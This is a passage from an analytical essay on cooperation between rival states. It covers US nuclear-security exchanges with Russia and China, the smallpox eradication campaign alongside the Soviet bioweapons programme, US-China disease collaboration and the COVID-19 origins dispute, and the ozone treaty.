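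But Gorbachev said this 15 years after taking office, and a failing economy and the Chernobyl accident also pushed him towards disarmament. Robock and colleagues cite the two leaders' 1985 declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but Reagan had used almost the same words in April 1982, before the first paper on smoke had attracted attention. The finding probably strengthened beliefs that both men already held, but it didn't determine how far they cut their arsenals. Sagan had suggested that between 500 and 2,000 warheads might be enough to cause a nuclear winter, and nine countries still have about 12,000 between them.

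Nuclear winter research largely died down after the Cold War. It revived in the 2000s, when scientists began studying the effects of a war between India and Pakistan, but the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) finds that government interest has stayed low. Congress did order the review that the National Academies published in 2025, and a United Nations panel will report in 2027, but Robock and colleagues say that key US agencies offer no money for such research. Some nuclear strategists argue against dwelling on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, because rivals might conclude that concern for the climate would stop the United States from using its weapons.

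## Nuclear weapons laboratories working with Russia and with China

In the 1990s American weapons designers began meeting their Russian and Chinese counterparts about a narrower danger than nuclear winter, the theft of a bomb or of enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build one. The United States ran separate exchanges with Russia and China, but both involved the same three American laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and covered much the same methods of guarding and counting nuclear material. The Russian exchange lasted about two decades, but the Chinese one collapsed within five years of the US government approving it.

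### Thousands of bombs in a bankrupt country

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its nuclear complex held thousands of weapons and enough material to make tens of thousands more, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*. Busch (2002) explains in *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting* that the Soviet state had protected this material mainly by controlling people. Wages at nuclear sites then plunged, giving guards and scientists a reason to steal just as the state was losing its power to frighten them.

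US senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, had already persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. This became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar.

The laboratories initiated contact themselves. American and Soviet weapons scientists already knew each other from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Siegfried Hecker, a metallurgist who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, first visited Russia's two weapons laboratories in 1992 and returned dozens of times. The collaboration began with basic science, such as using explosives to produce extremely strong magnetic fields. In *Epilogue* (2023), the closing chapter of a two-volume history of the exchange, Hecker argues that this research built the trust needed for cooperation on security. To get help with security, a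 laboratory has to show a former enemy where it is vulnerable.

### How to notice a theft

Fences and guards can stop an outsider, but an employee can carry material out. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a little at a time. The plant allowed for some loss during processing, and Smirnov kept his thefts within that allowance. The police caught him only by chance.

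Accounting can detect such a thief. At regular intervals the plant measures everything it holds and calculates

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + measured waste + closing stock).

The result should be zero, but no measurement is exact. If a plant handles a tonne of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the result could be 10 kilograms off without any theft. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. A plant that does the calculation every month checks about 83 kilograms at a time, so a 1 percent error is less than a kilogram.

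The American teams brought measuring instruments and computer records as well as fences, cameras and radiation detectors. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, credits the cooperation with helping to make nuclear security a distinct profession in Russia.

By February 2001 the US Energy Department had installed complete or partial security systems in 115 buildings, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. These buildings held 192 of the 603 tonnes of Russian nuclear material that the department considered at risk, and only 86 tonnes had complete protection. Work on several hundred tonnes had stalled because Russian officials feared revealing secrets.

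By autumn 2006 the Energy and Defense Departments had spent more than $2.2 billion on security at sites in Russia and other countries. The Energy Department reported that it had secured 175 buildings, but GAO objected that the department counted buildings as secured after only limited improvements. NNSA (2007), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories, reported work on 160 buildings in Russia and on more than three-quarters of the warhead sites it considered a concern.

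Hecker judges the whole effort a success because Russia lost no weapons and very little material. He has a stake in that judgment because he helped create the programme, and nobody can show what would have happened without it. But the auditors, who had no such stake, also found that security had improved.

### Russia stops accepting help

The exchange with Russia survived NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which infuriated Moscow, and Russia's 2008 war with Georgia. Its scientific side was already fading, though, because the two governments wanted different things from it.

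The Nunn-Lugar agreement of 1992, the legal basis for the work, expired in June 2013. It had protected American contractors from almost all liability for accidents, and Russia would not renew it on those terms. The two governments continued some of the work under a 2003 international agreement on nuclear clean-up, but Russia's defence ministry dropped out, which ended joint work on warhead sites and on dismantling missiles.

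After Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in early 2014, Hecker writes, Washington withheld approval for joint science and nuclear energy projects but offered to continue the nuclear security work. Moscow wanted the science and had lost interest in American help with nuclear security, and each government treated the cooperation the other wanted as a favour it could withdraw.

In December 2014 Russian officials told an American delegation in Moscow that the work with Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, was over. The Energy Department had to leave eight Rosatom sites unfinished, according to the Arms Control Association. The Deep Cuts Commission's *US-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* estimates that almost all the major equipment was already in place. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, told PRI (2015) that Russian leaders could no longer say, for political reasons, that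 "Russia is a weak country that needs US help to manage its material".

A few small projects continued, but in October 2016 Russia suspended a research agreement that the two governments had signed three years earlier. It also ended joint work on converting research reactors from bomb-grade uranium to fuel that is useless for weapons, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016). The same week, President Putin suspended an agreement under which each country was to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. He demanded an end to sanctions, among other things, before Russia would resume it. Russia was now using the danger of theft as leverage, and by 2020 GAO reported that Americans knew little about security at Russian sites.

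### A professor in Shanghai and the Chinese bomb

The contacts with China began earlier, and the Americans gained a great deal from them. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) traces them to Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1978. The Americans didn't know how close Yang was to the founders of China's bomb programme.

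In 1982 Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit the test site at Lop Nur, in China's far west. Agnew walked through the tunnels and brought home pieces of rock for his old colleagues to analyse. According to AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, what American visitors learned about the site's rock and tunnels later helped the United States estimate the size of Chinese tests. Agnew's hosts asked for help with electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without permission. The Energy Department refused, saying the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not allow it.

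Five Americans visited Lop Nur in 1990 at Yang's invitation, and three of them had links to foreign intelligence analysis. Hecker believes the hosts knew this and let them in anyway.

Hecker first went to China in March 1994, expecting the kind of disorder seen in Russia. At one institute near Beijing, safety and security practices were lax or absent, but Hecker did not find the wider turmoil. In July the State Department approved an exchange, and in October Hecker led a delegation to Mianyang, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads. The academy tested a bomb at Lop Nur that week without telling its guests.

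The Chinese scientists suggested working together on lasers, shock waves, computational physics and other basic science, as well as on safeguards. Washington approved a narrower list that included accounting for nuclear material, export controls, atmospheric modelling and ways of verifying the test ban that both countries signed in 1996. A committee of officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the White House and other agencies had to approve each topic. Yang had advised Hecker that a visiting scientist could deal directly with the academy, while an official had to go through the military, and that there should be "no mixing". Hecker thinks Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with the weapons scientists because of the official control.

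*The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999) describes strict controls, including background checks on Chinese visitors, who could not enter any classified area except the director's office. American delegations travelled as a group with their own interpreters, spoke only English to their hosts and reported to counterintelligence officers when they returned. Each country paid its own costs, and at its peak the programme funded the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory.

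The main achievement was a model storage room, which opened in July 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy near Beijing. It had motion detectors, locks that recognised the shape of a hand, bar codes on the containers and seals that showed any tampering. China supplied the room, the fence and the instruments for measuring the material, and the Americans supplied most of the rest. Scientists from both countries also wrote a bilingual handbook.

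The Chinese side also had limits. The Americans proposed that both countries record the tremors from mining explosions so that analysts could tell them apart from nuclear tests. According to Prindle's *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), the institute that ran China's test programme declined because the recordings might reveal how powerful its past tests had been. Even so, in late 1998 the two sides discussed joint work on detecting tests and planned to try one of the techniques from the model room at a Chinese fuel plant.

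### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese man walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with a document showing that China knew details of the W-88, a warhead that American submarines carry. Investigators at the Energy Department suspected a leak at Los Alamos. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate American satellite companies that had helped Chinese engineers find out why their rockets failed. Towards the end of its inquiry the committee also looked into the weapons laboratories.

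The committee finished its secret report in January 1999 and published a version in May. It concluded that China had stolen information on seven American warheads, and suggested that the exchanges had helped secrets leave the laboratories. On 6 March the New York Times reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos.

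The Congressional Research Service's *China* notes that prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information but never with espionage. Lee spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count. The judge apologised to him. Hecker thinks Lee committed egregious security violations for years, but says nobody has ever proved the charge of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

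However, a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the director of the CIA, concluded that espionage had given China basic design information on several modern American warheads and had probably sped up its weapons programme. The panel could not separate the effect of stolen secrets from that of published material and China's own research. It thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American ones. It also noted that scientific contacts could help with safety and with stopping the spread of weapons.

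Johnston and colleagues found no evidence that the exchange had given anything useful to China's weapons programme. Marco Di Capua, who wrote their chapter on the exchange, worked on Chinese affairs at Livermore and so had a reason to defend it. But Busch, writing from outside the laboratories, also says the exchange played no part in the espionage scandal.

Chinese institutions were the first to pull out, postponing visits and the new work on the test ban in February 1999. Sha Zukang, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, cancelled a visit to Sandia because having a Chinese official at a weapons laboratory would inflame passions further. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, China also suspended official arms control talks. By then Congress and US agencies were also strongly discouraging contact.

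The affair harmed other research too. According to Johnston and colleagues, the committee treated essentially every Chinese visitor as a potential spy, which also brought suspicion on Asian-born staff in American companies. Proposals to restrict foreign contacts threatened to make jobs less attractive at the laboratories, which already struggled to recruit. New rules on satellite exports required universities to register as munitions contractors and get a licence before discussing a research satellite with foreign colleagues.

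### A letter nobody would sign

Relations had improved by 2004, and Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, told Hecker that he wanted the exchange to resume. Qian Shaojun, the general in charge of China's warhead programme, would agree only if the Americans stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the head of the NNSA, could get officials in Washington to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial.

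The wording mattered personally to the Chinese scientists because much of the Chinese public had believed the Cox committee, and even friends and relatives of the men who built the bomb thought they had copied it. Neither side gave way, and the laboratory exchange never restarted.

Some of its work continued elsewhere. American laboratories returned to China's civilian institutes, where both sides held another demonstration in 2005, and helped secure radioactive material at 11 facilities near venues for the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The cooperation also led to a large training centre for nuclear security, which opened in Beijing in 2016. Hecker, who had moved to Stanford University, ran workshops there and in Beijing with experts from the weapons academy until the Covid pandemic interrupted them. The workshops covered theft, terrorism and North Korea's bomb. But American specialists had lost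 direct contact with the weapons sites and could not tell how far security there had improved.

### Why did one exchange last?

Spy scandals alone don't explain the difference. The FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, in 1994, and Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents, in 2001. Both had done enormous damage, but the Russian exchange continued. New security rules after the Cox Report made the exchange harder but didn't end it.

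Money made a difference. American funds paid for work at Russian sites, which gave Congress a large programme to protect, while the Chinese exchange sent no money abroad and employed about six people. An exchange that small has few defenders in a political controversy. But in 2014 Russia refused security work that Washington was still willing to pay for, so funding could keep the exchange going only while Russia needed the money.

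The Russian programme also had results that were easy to count, whereas the Chinese exchange had produced one model room and a handbook after four years. An official who wanted to close the Russian programme had to justify leaving buildings half-finished. Its results helped to defend it in Washington, but they eventually made it easier for Moscow to do without American help, since most of the equipment was already in place.

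Personal trust explains less about these exchanges than the participants tend to think. It opened closed sites in both countries, but the ties Yang built with Los Alamos between 1978 and 1994 did not save the Chinese exchange. Hecker says that Russian and American scientists still trusted one another after 2014, although their governments would not let them meet.

Russia's weakness best explains both the length of the exchange and its end. Russia had 603 tonnes of material at risk, about twenty times the upper estimate of China's whole stock, and could hardly pay its guards. In the sharing model, this made B, the benefit of cooperation, very large for Washington. Moscow needed the help and accepted the embarrassment until it became richer and more hostile to the West.

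K, the harm from leakage, was higher with China because China was behind in knowledge and its state remained in control. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45, so Russian designers had less to gain from American secrets than Chinese designers did. Hecker argues that the Chinese mostly wanted to learn how American laboratories recruit people and organise research, and that they later rebuilt their academy along similar lines. He means this as a defence against the charge of theft, but it also shows how hard leakage is to prevent. Counterintelligence officers can keep visitors away from documents, but they can't easily stop them from seeing how a good laboratory works. Members of Congress now make broader accusations about Chinese access to Energy Department research, and US officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American AI models.

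Both exchanges depended on national self-interest rather than an appeal to humanity. American officials spoke of "threat reduction", meaning threats to the United States, and Russia's government joined because it needed money and wanted to keep its weapons. When Hecker first raised nuclear terrorism with Chinese colleagues in 2004, they called it a foreign problem. Several visits and the prospect of hosting the Olympics eventually persuaded them that it could happen in China.

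A third exchange, between the Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories, has lasted longest. Russian specialists were running experiments at Mianyang by May 1993, and in June 2020 the head of the Chinese academy sent medical supplies to the Russian laboratories with a letter about their long cooperation. Hecker's review of Russian sources suggests that the two sides have worked mainly on science useful for weapons and have said little about theft or terrorism.

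## Smallpox and COVID-19

Rivals should find it easier to cooperate against a virus than to guard plutonium together. No government wants an epidemic at home, and a vaccine reveals nothing about a country's warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. The United States and China studied infectious diseases together for three decades, but after disputes over COVID-19 they cut back the joint research most closely related to the disease.

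### A Soviet proposal in Minneapolis

Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught its most common form and scarred many of the rest. By the 1950s vaccination had removed it from most of Europe and North America, but it was still widespread in Asia, Africa and Brazil. In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate it everywhere. The Soviet Union had not sent a delegation to the WHO's annual assembly for ten years. In *A Pox on Your Narrative*, Manela interprets the proposal as an attempt to seize the initiative in international health from the United States.

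Zhdanov argued that a single global campaign would cost less than vaccinating forever. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year, so it had to keep vaccinating, as did other rich countries. He offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year, freeze-dried to survive hot climates.

The assembly adopted the goal in 1959 but provided almost no money. The programme had one medical officer in Geneva, four field staff and a budget of $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The United States, the WHO's largest donor, was backing a campaign against malaria and regarded smallpox as a Soviet project.

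American specialists came to support eradicating smallpox before their government did. The mosquitoes that carry malaria were becoming resistant to the insecticide DDT, whereas smallpox spread only from person to person and nearly everyone who caught it showed symptoms. President Johnson took up the idea in 1965, when the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. He presented smallpox as a shared risk, declaring that no country was safe while it existed anywhere. But one of his officials, justifying such health programmes to Americans, left aside "soft-spoken questions of humanity and brotherhood" and argued that communism bred in disease and poverty.

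Each government was using the danger to gain an advantage over the other, but this did little harm because neither would gain prestige unless the campaign succeeded.

### Soviet vaccine and American money

In 1967, when the WHO launched its intensified programme, smallpox infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people and killed about two million. Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, moved to Geneva to run the programme. The WHO's director-general expected it to fail and, according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, wanted an American in charge so that Americans would get the blame. Soviet officials thought the job should have gone to a Russian. When Henderson nervously asked their delegation for more vaccine, its leader, Dmitry Venediktov, replied that Moscow had checked Henderson out, found him honest and would support him fully.

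The Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion vaccine doses. It gave about 1.4 billion directly to the countries concerned and the rest through the WHO. The United States gave fewer than 200 million doses but far more money. International spending came to $98 million, about a third of it from the WHO and other international bodies. The American share was $32 million, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States had been spending $15 million to $20 million a year on controlling smallpox at home, so ending that expense would recover its contribution in about two years.

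The original plan was to vaccinate nearly everyone. If each patient infects five others in a population without immunity, the disease dies out once more than 1 − 1/5, or 80 percent, of people are immune, because each patient then infects fewer than one other person on average. Reaching that share was hard in crowded countries with high birth rates, and a good national average could hide unprotected districts. Henderson's teams began to search for outbreaks instead and vaccinated the people around each one, which let them stop the disease without first vaccinating nearly everyone.

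Groups in the laboratory climate games cooperated well when they knew how much was needed. The smallpox campaign had an equally clear target of zero cases.

The specialists exchanged methods as well as supplies. Experts from five countries, including both superpowers, produced a manual for making and testing the vaccine, and laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of field samples. When some Soviet doses proved ineffective, Henderson settled the matter privately with Soviet colleagues and told WHO staff not to discuss such problems openly.

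The work continued through the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and through wars in Nigeria, Bangladesh and the Horn of Africa. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. An international commission certified the eradication in December 1979, and the WHO announced it in May 1980. The channel clearly meets the test for durability. Henderson recalled only one political quarrel, when the Soviet co-author of the final report refused to quote the dissident novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Manela's archival evidence suggests the relationship was more fragile than Henderson remembered.

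Manela attributes the success partly to neglect by leaders in Moscow and Washington, who approved the campaign but then showed little interest in it, so mid-level health officials could solve problems among themselves. The WHO also took the credit that neither superpower would have given the other. In the sharing model, K, the harm from leakage, was close to zero because the vaccine was more than 150 years old and neither country lost anything if the other learned to make it better.

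### The Soviet smallpox weapon

While Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate smallpox, the Soviet military was preparing to use it as a weapon. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons agency, left for the United States in 1992. His memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999), dates the first smallpox weapons factory to 1947, eleven years before Zhdanov's speech. Workers there injected the virus into hens' eggs, let it multiply and poured the contents into vats.

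According to the memoir, the weapons makers benefited from the medical work. After a traveller from India infected 46 people in Moscow in 1959, the Soviet government sent a medical team to help India fight the disease. KGB agents went too and brought back a strain that was highly virulent and kept well in storage. It became the main Soviet smallpox weapon, and in the 1970s the military command ordered a stockpile of twenty tons. Igor Domaradskij, another senior scientist in the programme, wrote in his own memoirs that Zhdanov chaired the secret council that guided its research.

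The claim about the KGB's role in India depends on Alibek's account, and he later worked in American biodefence, which gave him a reason to stress the threat. But other evidence supports the main charge. National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* lists smallpox among the weapons that the Soviet Union had developed by the early 1970s. It also describes an accident at a test site in the Aral Sea, where wind carried the virus to a research ship and a scientist on board caught it. The scientist infected 11 other people, and five of them died. Other accounts give ten cases and three deaths.

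The study dates the accident to 1972, but most accounts date it to 1971. Atlas and Clover, in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, consider the weapons programme beyond question but want further investigation of the outbreak's source. The Soviet government didn't report the outbreak to the WHO, although Soviet experts were helping it press other countries to report theirs.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, while secretly starting a much larger programme to develop them. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, had pressed for the programme. Soviet genetics was far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had forced biologists to follow the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Communist Party would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full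 support". Presenting the research as a security need brought in money that an appeal to health could not.

Eradicating smallpox made it more useful as a weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating. Soon after the WHO announced eradication in 1980, Soviet planners added smallpox to a list of weapons to improve. In 1987 Alibek took charge of work on a new version at Vector, a laboratory in Siberia. Since 1994 Vector has also held one of the world's two authorised stocks of the virus. The other is at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. Other countries may have kept hidden samples. Tucker explains in *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* that nobody could prove otherwise, because the virus survives in small frozen vials and a tiny sample can be grown into a large quantity.

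The eradication campaign gave the West no warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Western governments learned its scale from defectors, the first of whom left in 1989. The scientists had good reason to trust one another on vaccines, but that trust was no guide to what their governments were doing elsewhere.

### Three decades of work with China

The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in 1979, the year they established diplomatic relations. According to *The Rise and Fall of the US-China Health Relationship* (2021), the two countries gave emerging infectious diseases as much attention as any other health topic. *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* traces the influenza work to discussions in 1978 and agreements in 1989. The American CDC paid for laboratory training and the sharing of virus samples, at first directly and later through the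 WHO.

The collaboration grew after SARS, a disease caused by a new coronavirus that appeared in southern China in late 2002. Chinese officials hid its extent for months, and it killed nearly 800 people worldwide. The embarrassment persuaded Beijing to invest in disease control. Eco-Business' *Broken China-US relations put the world's health at risk*, an opinion piece, credits the American agency with helping its Chinese counterpart change from a research institute into an agency that responds to outbreaks. Together they built one of the world's largest influenza surveillance networks, which grew from 8 laboratories in 2000 to more than 400 by 2014.

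When people in eastern China began dying of a new bird flu, H7N9, in 2013, Chinese scientists published its genetic sequences at once and soon sent samples to laboratories abroad. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the United States sent hundreds of medical staff to West Africa, and China sent supplies and a smaller number of people, according to CSIS's *How Foes Can Defeat a Common Enemy*.

Cooperation was weakening before COVID-19. The New York Times reported in August 2018 that China had been withholding H7N9 samples for more than a year. The United States was also cutting back its CDC staff in China, which fell from about 47 to 14 after President Trump took office in 2017, according to Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*. *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020) found that no American staff remained there to deal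 with a threat like the new coronavirus.

One of the lost jobs belonged to Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease-control agency and helped train its outbreak investigators. According to KFF's *CDC Epidemiologist Embedded With China's Disease Control Agency Left Post In July*, Quick left in July 2019, during the trade war, after learning that the post would end in September. A successor might have heard of the outbreak in Wuhan sooner than Washington did, but that is far from certain because local officials were slow to pass bad news even to Beijing.

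### The missing records from Wuhan

The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in Wuhan in December 2019. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by the first days of January, but on 3 January the health authorities told laboratories not to publish anything about the disease without permission. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, allowed Edward Holmes, a colleague in Sydney, to post the genome online on 11 January, and vaccine designers started work from it within days. On 12 January the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". The release of the genome was probably the most valuable scientific exchange of the pandemic, and it depended on Zhang knowing Holmes and taking a risk.

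In February a WHO mission that included two Americans visited China. The US and Chinese governments began to quarrel almost immediately. Taylor, a Reuters reporter, writes that Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, accused China of censoring doctors and journalists, and that Trump began to speak of the "Chinese virus". China expelled reporters from three American newspapers. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan.

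Leaders still talked about a shared danger. In May 2020 Xi Jinping told the WHO's assembly that the world should build a "global community of health for all" and promised $2 billion. He supported an international review, but only once the pandemic was under control. The WHO meanwhile tried to get case information from China without losing its access. According to CSIS's smallpox study, critics found the WHO too conciliatory, and the United States called it "China-centric" and temporarily stopped funding it.

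China and the WHO agreed on a joint study of the virus's origin. Seventeen Chinese and 17 international experts worked on it in Wuhan from 14 January to 10 February 2021. In their report, they rated a route from bats to people through another animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". They identified 174 cases from December 2019, but the Chinese side did not hand over the raw records for each patient. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, said on the day the report was published that all hypotheses remained open.

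Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international team, later said in a Danish documentary that the Chinese experts had agreed to mention the laboratory hypothesis only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. If so, the two sides negotiated part of their scientific conclusion, much as the test-ban experts had negotiated over control posts in 1958. In July 2021, Tedros proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China rejected it that month.

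The WHO then set up a new advisory group, which reported in June 2025. The group judged that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets or information about safety at the city's laboratories. Some data had come out only by chance, when a French researcher noticed raw sequences from a Wuhan market that Chinese scientists had uploaded to an international database in early 2023. Some samples contained both the virus and genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. That is consistent with infected animals having been at the market but doesn't prove it.

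In 2025 the American and Chinese governments published rival accounts of where COVID-19 came from. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak from a Chinese laboratory as the origin. A Chinese government paper issued that April suggested that the virus might have emerged in the United States. American intelligence agencies disagree, and most hold their views with low confidence. The CIA came to favor the laboratory explanation in January 2025, also with low confidence.

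The origin of COVID-19 was still unresolved in 2026. IANS's *Covid victims deserve truth* (2026) describes a new report that says a firm answer is extraordinarily difficult to reach without Chinese cooperation. According to the report, the US government could determine on its own whether American agencies had funded risky research in Wuhan.

The United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after Trump ordered it, so it has less influence over any further inquiry there. It also has no part in the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025. The agreement's central component is to be a system in which countries share samples of dangerous viruses and receive a share of the resulting vaccines and drugs. According to WHO (2026), members were still negotiating the terms in July.

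### Why the pandemic divided them

COVID-19 endangered both countries. It killed over a million Americans and, after China dropped its restrictions in late 2022, probably more than a million people in China. The value of sharing, B, was also high, because records of the earliest cases could help prevent another pandemic.

However, sharing exposed China to blame, a risk that had nothing to do with technology. Records that pointed to a market would show that the state had failed to police the wildlife trade after SARS, and records that pointed to a laboratory would be worse. Blame could also be expensive. In March 2025 an American judge ordered China to pay the state of Missouri more than $24 billion, mainly for hoarding protective equipment, though Missouri is unlikely to collect most of it. In the sharing model, blame raises K, just as a leaked weapon design does.

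Blame also explains why cooperation on other outbreaks went better. Nobody held either superpower responsible for smallpox, and Ebola had broken out in other countries. The Soviet Union shared 1.7 billion doses of smallpox vaccine but kept quiet about the outbreak at Aralsk, which its weapons test had probably caused. In both channels, scientists could share ways to fight a disease more easily than evidence about who had released it.

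Suspicion of the research itself did more to end joint work on viruses. *Synergistic China–US Ecological Research is Essential for Global Emerging Infectious Disease Preparedness*, published in February 2020, listed the Wuhan Institute of Virology among the partners in a US-funded programme to find dangerous viruses before they spread. Two months later the US National Institutes of Health cancelled a grant that had funded the institute's studies of bat coronaviruses.

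Some of this research makes a virus more infectious or deadly to find out which changes are dangerous, and the results could also help someone build a weapon. In January 2021 the US State Department said that the institute had done secret work with the Chinese military, but American intelligence agencies concluded that the virus was not a biological weapon. Chinese officials demanded an inspection of Fort Detrick, the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Neither side could easily disprove the other's charge, the same difficulty Tucker describes with hidden smallpox. The two governments brought this distrust to their official AI talks, whose agenda includes the use of AI to make biological weapons.

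Domestic politics made all this worse, particularly in 2020, when Trump was running for re-election and the Chinese government was presenting its control of the virus as proof of its system's strength. Brandeis University's *How could better US-China relations help fight pandemics?* also blames cuts to the American global health budget, which weakened the joint programme before COVID-19 emerged.

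But a new US administration didn't repair the channel. President Biden took the United States back into the WHO in 2021, and China rejected the second phase of the origins study six months later. In 2023 Biden's administration barred the Wuhan institute from federal health funding for ten years. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous virus-altering experiments in China and other "countries of concern".

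Some cooperation has survived. In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their 1979 science agreement for five years, but limited it to basic research and added rules on reciprocal access to data. In *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship*, Seligsohn recommends restoring the American health offices in China and prioritizing the joint use of data.

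## The ozone layer, the IPCC and the US-China climate talks

China could withhold the Wuhan patient records, but foreign scientists can measure, without a country's permission, much of the gas it releases, because gases cross borders. The treaty that protects the ozone layer has remained in force since before the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has kept working without the US government. The official climate talks between the United States and China have been far less stable.

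### How scientists measured ozone loss

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy it. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks off chlorine atoms, which react with ozone:

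Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Scientists measure the ozone layer by comparing sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one of which is absorbed much more strongly by ozone. Clouds and dust dim both about equally, so the ratio shows how much ozone is overhead. A normal layer is about 300 Dobson units, or 3 millimetres of pure ozone at sea-level pressure. With the sun overhead, and ignoring light scattered by the air, 300 units cut the ratio to about 29 percent of its value above the atmosphere, compared with about 54 percent for 150 units.

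In May 1985 three British scientists reported that October ozone readings at an Antarctic station had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to below 200. Scientists still disagreed about the cause when governments met in Montreal two years later, and American aircraft were only then flying into the ozone hole to look for chlorine compounds. The negotiators relied instead on forecasts of slow ozone loss worldwide. In one assessment, about 150 scientists from 11 countries had estimated that CFC emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually reduce global ozone by about 9 percent.

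Western scientists did most of this work, but the Soviet government accepted its main conclusions. Both superpowers had signed the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed its members to share ozone research but did not require them to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev named ozone as a subject for joint study. A Soviet rocket carried a NASA ozone instrument into orbit on 15 August 1991, four days before the attempted coup in Moscow. The instrument worked until late 1994, three years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

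### Substitutes, trade rules and results

The Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by about the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban. The treaty weights each chemical by the damage it does:

controlled amount = (tonnes of chemical 1 × its ozone-depleting potential) + (tonnes of chemical 2 × its ozone-depleting potential) + …

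CFC-11 scores 1, and CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, scores 0.8. A country that used 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 started at 140 and had to reach 70, but it could choose which chemical to cut. This suited Japan, whose electronics companies depended on CFC-113. The Soviet Union won an allowance for factories it was already building and signed that December.

The treaty also barred members from buying CFCs from countries outside it, and later from selling to them. A country that stayed out to make cheap CFCs would therefore lose most of its customers. China and India still refused to join until rich countries agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined the following year.

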